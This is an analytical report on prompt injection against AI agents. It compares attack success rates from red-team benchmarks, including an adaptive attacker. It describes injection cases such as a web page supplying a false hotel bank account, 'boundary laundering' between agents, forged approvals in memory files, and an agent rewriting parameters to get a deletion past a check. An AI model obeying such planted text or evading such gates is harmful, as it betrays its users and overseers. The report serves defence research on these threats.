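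Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but left on the classifiers that detect dangerous cyber and biology requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered in 23 per cent of the runs, including about half of the coding runs, so the score for Fable 5.1 partly reflects the older model. This made little difference to the result. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs answered by Opus 4.8 and four of the 5,471 answered by Fable 5.1.

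Among the models from other companies, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2 per cent after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan reached those models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. A gap this wide probably reflects a real difference, but the setups were not identical.

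A harder test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against the newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also repeated the test with its probes, detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions. All results in the table are for models that reason before they answer.

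| Model | Fixed benchmark, 15 attempts | Shade, successful attempts | Shade, scenarios broken | Same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42%, 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the fixed benchmark, but attackers in Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Anthropic correctly calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model "on this benchmark", but Opus 5 would be a better choice than Fable 5.1 for a coding agent that faces a persistent attacker.

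A model's score can also change between cards, even when the benchmark has the same name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent after fifteen attempts for Opus 5, taken from the card published with that model. The Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting between the two cards, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became weaker.

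Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the travel assistant books by clicking through a hotel's website, its owner can learn very little about its security from a coding test score.

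Companies do not all measure the same thing. VentureBeat compared the system cards for two older models and found that Anthropic relied on campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its own rules. A model can also get better at resisting attacks from outsiders but worse at refusing malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 in every reported test of prompt injection, but refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

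### What repeated attempts add up to

In PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, a success rate of 1 per cent against an adaptive attacker counts as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Repetition is one reason. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

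If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the probability of at least one success in $k = 100$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose a share $w_i$ of the targets each have a chance $q_i$ of falling to any one attempt. The average chance after $k$ attempts is then

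$$P_k = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,(1-q_i)^k$$

All three situations below have the same success rate on the first attempt.

| Situation | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 1% chance of falling | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One target in ten has a 10% chance, and the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One target in a hundred always falls, and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

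Published results lie between these extremes. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred. VentureBeat places this test in coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes it only as a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. In Shade, the attacker never succeeded against Fable 5.1 in nine of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt had had an independent 9.26 per cent chance of success, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in any given scenario would have been less than one in 100 million.

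An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so a success rate measured from independent single attempts may be too low for this kind of attacker.

Anthropic describes its Shade test as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and every failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. This argument is fair for an attacker who has to send a new email each time, but weaker when the target is a popular product, because attackers can open their own accounts and practise there before contacting anyone.

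Attackers can also target many victims once each, rather than one victim repeatedly. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each inbox and the attack has a 1 per cent success rate, about ten agents would obey the email on average. That average does not depend on the attempts being independent, but if the agents all use the same model and harness, the results may cluster, so that the email fails everywhere or works in hundreds of inboxes at once.

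### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on practice tasks in which a web page or tool result contains a planted instruction. The training rewards the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instruction, and penalises it for obeying. Over many examples, the model becomes less likely to follow such instructions. Training goes further than a system prompt that tells the model to be careful, because it changes the model's weights, and so the probabilities in $\pi_\theta$.

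The system cards suggest that training of some kind makes a large difference. Shade's attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts and in 7 of 40 scenarios, even without probes, compared with 9.26 per cent and 31 scenarios for Fable 5.1. Both models come from the same company and faced identical scenarios, but the success rate per attempt differed thirtyfold, so greater ability evidently doesn't bring greater resistance.

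The cards cannot show how much of that difference came from training against injections. The models also differ in other ways, and Shade's attacker had practised on earlier Claude models, so its methods may transfer better to some later models than to others. A better experiment would compare the same model before and after the training, with a new attacker for each version.

Training a model to resist malicious instructions can also make it ignore useful ones, and a simple test can miss this. A model that has learned to ignore every instruction in an email would not use the conference organisers' group code, and the traveller would pay full price for her hotel. A test will detect this problem only if some of its legitimate tasks depend on instructions in retrieved text. If all the embedded instructions in a test are hostile, a model that ignores every one gets the best score.

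### Marking untrusted text

A harness can help the model by marking text that came from outside. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, which PYMNTS describes as a way to isolate untrusted inputs. The harness might put a boundary around a hotel review, or insert an unusual character between all its words, and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The inserted characters run through the whole passage, so the model can still recognise the text as external halfway down a long page.

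Marking adds little overhead, and a developer can add it without retraining the model. The harness should change the mark each session, since an attacker who knows it could try to imitate the closing mark and make the rest of the review look trusted. Heavier changes to the text, such as encoding the whole passage, separate it more clearly but can make it harder for the model to understand.

The mark identifies where text came from, but the model still has to act on that information. Marking also works poorly for some channels. A mark that forbade the agent to follow a skill's instructions would make the skill useless. The harness usually doesn't mark text that the traveller pastes into her own message, because it treats that text as hers.

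### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for signs of an attack. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields. Anthropic's probes check tool results before the model acts on them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, now the default, a second classifier checks the tool calls that the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that because the probes and the classifier check different stages, an attack would have to defeat both independently.

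With Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of Shade attempts that succeeded by 78 per cent, from 9.26 per cent to 2.05 per cent. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell by only 42 per cent, from 31 to 18, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one to get past the probes. The first figure is more useful to a defender who expects a single hostile email, and the second to one who expects a long campaign.

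For Sonnet 5 without reasoning, the attack success rate rose slightly when the probes were on, from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent. That is about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts without the probes and 16 with them, a difference well within chance. The result does show that a detector has little left to catch when the model already resists nearly every attack in the test.

A second layer adds less protection when it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If each layer misses one attack in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes are unrelated. An injection that reads like ordinary business correspondence may get past both layers, because neither the text nor the resulting action looks unusual.

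Detectors also stop honest work, and here the arithmetic of repetition counts against the defender. Take a hypothetical detector that wrongly flags one clean tool result in 200. If the travel assistant reads 50 results while planning a trip, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

More than a fifth of honest trips would then trigger a false alarm. The rarity of injections makes the problem worse. Researchers found roughly one injection per 78,000 web addresses on the open web, and at that rate this detector would produce about 390 false alarms for each page that contained an injection. The same problem reduced the precision of the models that screened agent cards.

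The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. If it cuts the suspicious paragraph and carries on, the traveller may lose one hotel review. Ending the task or asking her each time is more disruptive, and she may soon stop reading the warnings. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

Anthropic's card reports the attacks that get past its probes but not how often the probes flag harmless text, so the benefit of this safeguard is easier to see than its drawbacks. The company's other classifiers give some idea of what those drawbacks can be. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing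 commands, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. These classifiers look for misuse by the user rather than injected instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how much the probes interfere with harmless work, but it does show that filters can measurably reduce the useful work an agent does for honest users.

### Whether training can make the risk low enough

People who think prompt injection can be brought under control have better evidence than they did a year ago. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests, and presents this as a possible solution for browsers. Fable 5.1's attack success rate was 1.0 per cent after fifteen attempts, while most rivals' rates exceeded 24 per cent, which suggests that many products are much less secure than developers already know how to make them. On this view,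 prompt injection could become like email spam, which nobody has eliminated but most people can live with.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios do not show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers do, a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes at least one time in twenty. The sample is also unlikely to be fair. The attacks in Fable 5.1's browser test came from earlier tests on Opus 4.7, and some still worked on newer models when the extra safeguards were off. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Defences that their developers had tested only on fixed attacks have generally done much worse against adaptive attackers.

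Sceptics mostly accept that attack success rates are falling but don't think this is enough. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Poireault reports that Fogel, the OWASP contributor who calls it an unsolved architectural problem, wants defenders to move beyond prevention and limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. David C's comparison with SQL injection leads to the same advice, because training only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and an attacker can search for the cases where it fails.

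The two sides disagree partly about which attacker to plan for. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 hostile messages a year. If these were like the attacks in Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where five of 7,124 runs succeeded, Fable 5.1 would follow about seven of them. At Shade's success rate without probes, it would follow more than 900. Real messages would differ from both sets of attacks, so neither number is a forecast. Most criminals today probably send something closer to the Gray Swan attacks, but a company with secrets worth months of a skilled attacker's time should plan for attacks like Shade's.

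They also disagree about what counts as low. Obeying seven malicious messages a year would be a nuisance if the agents could only summarise articles, but might be ruinous if they could make large payments without approval. Better training can reduce the number from seven to one, but it doesn't limit the damage that one message could do, which depends on the permissions the company has given its agents.

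## Limits enforced outside the model

An agent that reads enough hostile text will eventually follow some of it. But the model can only propose tool calls, and the harness controls whether they run, so ordinary software can prevent harm even after an attack has misled the model. Training and filters reduce $P(A \mid E)$, the chance that the model acts on hostile text it has read, while limits outside the model reduce $P(H \mid A)$, the chance that the action then causes harm.

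### Checking one payment

Suppose the traveller's flight cost 390 euros, which leaves 510 for the hotel, and the hotel's server has offered a room for 420. The assistant then opens a web page which falsely states that the hotel has a new bank account. The model accepts this and prepares to pay the new account. A harness that checks tool calls could handle the payment as follows:

1. The model proposes a call to the payment tool. The harness holds the call, so no money moves yet.
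2. The harness separates the call into its arguments, here the amount, the payee and the payment reference.
3. It looks up the source of each argument in its own records, ignoring any explanation from the model.
4. It applies a policy to each argument and its source.
5. It allows the call, asks the traveller, or refuses.

| Argument | Source | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: 420 euros | Hotel server | Any source, up to the 510 euros left | Allow |
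| Payee: the new account | Web page | Allow payees the traveller named or saved, and ask about others | Ask |
| Reference: her name and dates | Saved details and the conference email | Hotels may receive these | Allow |

If $r_i$ is the result for argument $i$, and the results run from allow through ask to refuse in order of strictness, the decision is

$$\text{decision} = \max_i\ r_i$$

A single doubtful argument therefore stops the payment until the traveller answers. The confirmation dialog should show her that the account number came from a web page and not from the hotel's server. She needs that fact to decide, and a dialog that only asked whether to pay the hotel 420 euros would hide it.

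Writing the policy is harder than applying it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a stricter rule for payments, in which "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means that the rule must hold at every step of every possible run. It would stop the theft, but it would also stop every honest booking if the harness treated the hotel server as untrusted, because the price of a room always comes from the hotel. A looser rule could allow any payee that the hotel server names, which would spare the traveller a question but let a dishonest server choose the account.

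The third step is the hardest to build, because a finished call doesn't record which text supplied the account number.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, avoids this problem by redesigning the agent. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the traveller's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program for the whole task. For the Lisbon trip, the program might search the inbox, extract the dates, request a list of rooms, and book the cheapest one near the venue. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and room descriptions and fills in the values the program needs.

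A hostile review can't make this agent email the inbox to a stranger, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The review might still change a value, such as the payee, so the software that runs the program (the interpreter) labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labelled arguments against the operator's policy.

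Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where an orchestrator delegates to specialised agents. They adapted the AgentDojo benchmark and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Shumailov also worked on this study, so it is not an independent test of CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL, in the last column, is the researchers' extension of CaMeL to several agents.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
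|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers set no policies, so the table measures only the effect of separating planning from untrusted data. Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist an adaptive attacker. For a recent model, the main reason to use CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the hostile text is.

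That protection substantially reduces how many tasks agents complete. On 112 tasks from a different benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the program's steps were set before any results were available. For example, if the conference organisers' email contains a group code for the hotel, CaMeL will use the code only if the program already includes a step to look for one. In some of the failed tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

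CaMeL also has to trust everything the privileged model reads, including tool descriptions and the user's message. A poisoned description or a prefilled link could therefore influence the program. Pinning tool descriptions would help against poisoning but not against prefilled links.

Connecting several CaMeL agents creates another vulnerability. In one demonstration, an orchestrator summarised job applicants' details from a database and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The summary included a line planted in the database. The messaging agent treated the orchestrator's whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted line and also emailed the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Multi-CaMeL prevents it by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction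 that depends on a tool's output. The researchers' argument covers agents arranged as a tree under one orchestrator, but not yet agents that exchange messages as equals, which A2A permits.

The labels can be wrong too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, identifies dependencies that CaMeL's interpreter misses. Suppose a program starts with hotel A and switches to hotel B if a web page lists A as closed. If the page doesn't, the program never runs the line that switches hotels, and the choice of A keeps its trusted label even though the page determined it. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking catches every such dependency.

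Because CaMeL produces a written program, CaMeLoT can also check that program before the agent calls any tool. It uses a model checker, software that searches all the paths a program could take. If it found, for example, a path that reaches the payment without asking the traveller, it could send that path back to the privileged model for repair. It sometimes rejects a safe program because it simplifies loops.

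### Matching text to its source

AGATE, the gate by Zhang and colleagues described in the threat model, lets the model choose each step after reading the previous result. It records short fragments of the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads. When the model proposes a call that would send something out or change a protected asset, AGATE compares the call's arguments with those fragments. It separately checks whether the operator's settings or a genuine approval permits the action, and no language model takes part in the decision.

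An approval covers only the exact tool and arguments the user saw. If the traveller approves a payment of 420 euros to one account and the model then changes the account number, AGATE requires a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses, but a repeat of the same action triggers another review. If nobody is present to answer, AGATE denies the call and saves it for the operator to check later.

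Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE on 12 simulated business tasks. In one, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had permanently approved refunds. When the operator had not declared any tools as permitted, AGATE denied the refund because no genuine approval covered it. When the operator had permitted the refund tool for general use, which is more convenient, the refund no longer required the user's approval, and only AGATE's check on the data remained.

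In another task, the agent was supposed to empty a mailbox only if it had standing approval, and the memory file again contained a forged approval. AGATE's data check blocked a call, but the agent rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated tool for permanent deletion. Text matching works best for text an agent must copy exactly, such as an account number, but poorly for a summary or translation of a private email. CaMeL's labels would still apply to that summary or translation.

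Matching also interferes with legitimate tasks. In six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks, AGATE denied at least one call. Of the eight denials, five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two were false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. They also do not report overall attack success rates with and without AGATE on the same harness, so their study shows how the checks behave but not how much they reduce the risk of attack.

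### Rules that the user confirms

ClawGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, has the model draft a policy for each task, since few users would write one themselves. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model lists the sites, files and commands the task should need, so a web page can't influence the list. The user can edit the list, but the operator's own rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, take priority over anything the user adds. During the task, ClawGuard allows calls that match the list, refuses calls that match a ban, and asks the user about the rest.

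Zhao and colleagues tested it in OpenClaw with five models. The table gives the average attack success rate across the models.

| Where the attack was | Benchmark | No added defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | SkillInject | 34.3% | 8.3% |
| Tool descriptions | MCPTox | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| MCP tools | MCP Security Bench | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| Web pages and local files | AgentDojo | 1.4% | 0.0% |

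Web-page attacks probably had a low success rate against undefended agents because the attacks were old and recognisable. Agents did far worse in AgentS4D, where Zhou and colleagues tailored the web pages to each task.

In these security tests, ClawGuard automatically refused every call that it would have asked the user about. With no approvals, agents kept 87.4 per cent of their normal success on harmless tasks. They kept 95.1 per cent when the researchers allowed up to three approvals per task, but readers should not combine that figure with the attack rates in the table, because the researchers never measured attacks with a user who could approve calls. Success fell most on web tasks, where agents kept 78.5 per cent with no approvals and 91.7 per cent with up to three, because it is hard to predict which sites an agent will need. The traveller would have the same problem with hotels she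 hasn't heard of yet, because she can't list them in advance.

The model that drafts the rules is also the model the attacker tries to mislead. It drafts them before seeing any hostile text, but a weak model may still draft them badly. With no approvals, the loss of usefulness ranged from 8.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 21.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules.

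Some attacks used only the files and tools that the task required, so the rules did not block them. One malicious skill told the agent to give websites about green energy a high score without reviewing them. Another made it favour natural remedies while editing a health document. A planted review that steers the assistant towards a worse hotel within the budget would get past ClawGuard for the same reason, and past CaMeL and AGATE if their policies permitted the booking.

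### Permissions based on what a tool does

These defences check the call that the model proposes, but a tool can behave differently from its description once the call has started. ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, compares a tool's description with its behaviour. It records the tool's system calls, runs the tool with mock services, and analyses the source code if it is available. It then applies logical rules to admit, restrict or reject the tool. While the agent works, ToolGuardian uses further rules to check each call against the permissions for the task. These rules can, for example, block network access after the agent has read sensitive files.

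Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions. Without source analysis, it rejected six of the malicious tools and restricted the other two, along with all eight harmless ones. With source analysis, it rejected a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless tools because they had powerful abilities. One was an administrative tool that could run programs and capture the screen. Legitimate tools may need such abilities, so a permission can't be judged by its power alone.

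The run-time rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software does what they intended. Two alternatives, conventional code and a language model that received the full policy, also scored 20 out of 20.

This approach suits tools that run on the user's own machine. The hotel's booking tool runs on the hotel company's server, where the traveller cannot trace its behaviour or read its code. She can only limit what her assistant sends to it.

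### Meta's Rule of Two

Detailed policies are difficult to write, and some developers may prefer a simple limit on what an agent can combine. Meta proposed one in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
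- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property includes making changes as well as sending data out, so it also covers a deleted file or a misdirected payment. The travel assistant has all three and would need approval, or a new session for part of the work.

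The rule is easy to apply during design, when a developer can still leave out a tool. But it does not distinguish a payment of five euros from one of five thousand, and an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that has no private data but reads malicious reviews and can make bookings might book the wrong hotel. Because the rule is a guideline, it has no attack success rate of its own. How well it works depends on the software that keeps the sessions apart and on whether saved memory carries hostile text from one session to the next.

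### Sandboxes, narrow credentials and outgoing traffic

Some limits don't require the harness to interpret a call. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and devices the agent's code can reach. A restriction on outgoing traffic lets the agent contact only approved addresses. A narrow credential gives access to only one account or one kind of action. For instance, the traveller could give her assistant a virtual payment card with a 900-euro limit. Even if every other check failed, an attacker could not take more than 900 euros from the card.

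Government advice relies heavily on such limits. The NSA (2026) and its partners released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) summary, the guidance advises introducing agents gradually, keeping them to low-risk tasks, and enforcing strict controls on privileges, with continuous monitoring and human oversight. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies recommend isolation and continued human approval of high-impact actions. In August, after an incident involving an agent's unintended behaviour, the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access.

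By that standard, the traveller should not connect her whole inbox and her bank card to the same assistant. She could instead forward only the invitation and enter the payment details herself, which would remove most of the danger but also make the assistant much less convenient. The advice is a sound default for people who can't assess an agent's security, but it doesn't explain how to secure an agent whose job requires sensitive access.

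Each of these limits also has gaps. An approved address can pass data on to an unapproved one, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. A travel assistant that compares unfamiliar hotels needs wide access to the web, so it could not do its job with a short list of approved addresses. A developer could split the task into a browsing session with wide access but no private data, and a booking session that can contact only the hotel and the payment company.

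Attackers may also switch to tools that remain available. In one OpenClaw deployment, after Zhang and colleagues narrowed the agent's ability to run commands, the number of attack chains that did harm through a reading tool rose from three to eight. They did not compare the same attacks before and after, so this is only weak evidence of a shift. Deng and colleagues report that mistakes in OpenClaw's sandbox settings often let a restricted session gain extra privileges and reach sensitive tools on the host computer.

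### Why people stop reading approval requests

All these designs leave some decisions to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and the payment to the new account is one such action. The traveller can phone the hotel to ask about its bank account, which the model and the harness may both be unable to do.

Approval works less well when requests are frequent and almost always harmless. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 15 times per trip, and one trip in 500 includes a single hostile request. Only one request in 7,500 is hostile, so someone who approves everything without reading will almost always be right and will save time on every trip. People learn that reading the requests is a waste of effort, and they are already in the habit of skipping it when the hostile one arrives. This may explain why many Claude Desktop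 users choose "Always Allow".

Approval can fail for other reasons too, as the WhatsApp and Claude Dispatch attacks showed. The approval request has to show the arguments that matter and appear somewhere an attacker can't reach.

A harness can ask for approval less often by allowing routine calls within fixed limits. It might let the assistant search freely and spend up to a set amount with saved payees, and ask only about new payees and private data leaving the session. The traveller would then answer one or two questions per trip, each about something she can judge. If she doesn't answer within a set time, ClawGuard blocks the call. This is safer than treating silence as consent, but she may lose the room.

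There is little evidence on how well this works over months of use. Zhao and colleagues say they did not measure the long-term burden of approvals. Their results with a limit of three approvals per task show that a few questions can be enough for most test tasks, but not whether people would still read them after a hundred tasks.

### Flaws in the enforcing code

A check that runs outside the model can still have bugs. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code that turns a model's output into actions on the user's computer. They note that every part of this code runs with the agent's full privileges. For example, if a harness runs a skill's setup program before checking permission, even a good policy cannot block that program.

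OpenClaw's repository published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Researchers collected them all and could recover the faulty code for 446. The most common flaw, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, in which the software lets someone act without the required permission. Another 31 flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 let an attacker insert commands. Twelve of the 446 were critical and 134 were high-severity.

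These numbers are serious for software that stands between a misled model and the user's files. They are high partly because many people were searching a popular open-source project for faults, so a product with fewer advisories is not necessarily safer. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the 446 flaws, and the researchers mainly used them to test whether automatic scanners could find such faults.

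Two general-purpose scanners detected only 21.7 and 13.8 per cent of the 217 most recent flaws, which the researchers had set aside for testing. With rules written for agents, the rates rose to 66.8 and 75.1 per cent. These rates overstate the scanners' performance, because a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later changed counted as a detection. When the researchers ran the new rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six, or about one in eight, were real problems.

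The defences can have similar gaps. AGATE holds changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator approves them, but only if they are made with the usual writing and editing tools. A shell command that changes the same file needs a separate control. In OpenCode, one of the three harnesses AGATE supports, the version Zhang and colleagues tested could record a suspicious call but not stop it. Designers also have to decide what happens if the check crashes. In the DeepSeek harness, AGATE refuses the call, which keeps the agent safe but lets an attacker who can trigger the crash stop the agent from working.

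Jin and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee for their Agentao harness, which also separates the model's proposals from the host's permission to act. Developers can fix a faulty permission check, but someone who runs OpenClaw on their own laptop is protected only after installing the update. In the spring of 2026, a week-old version of OpenClaw could be missing fixes for about 40 published flaws.
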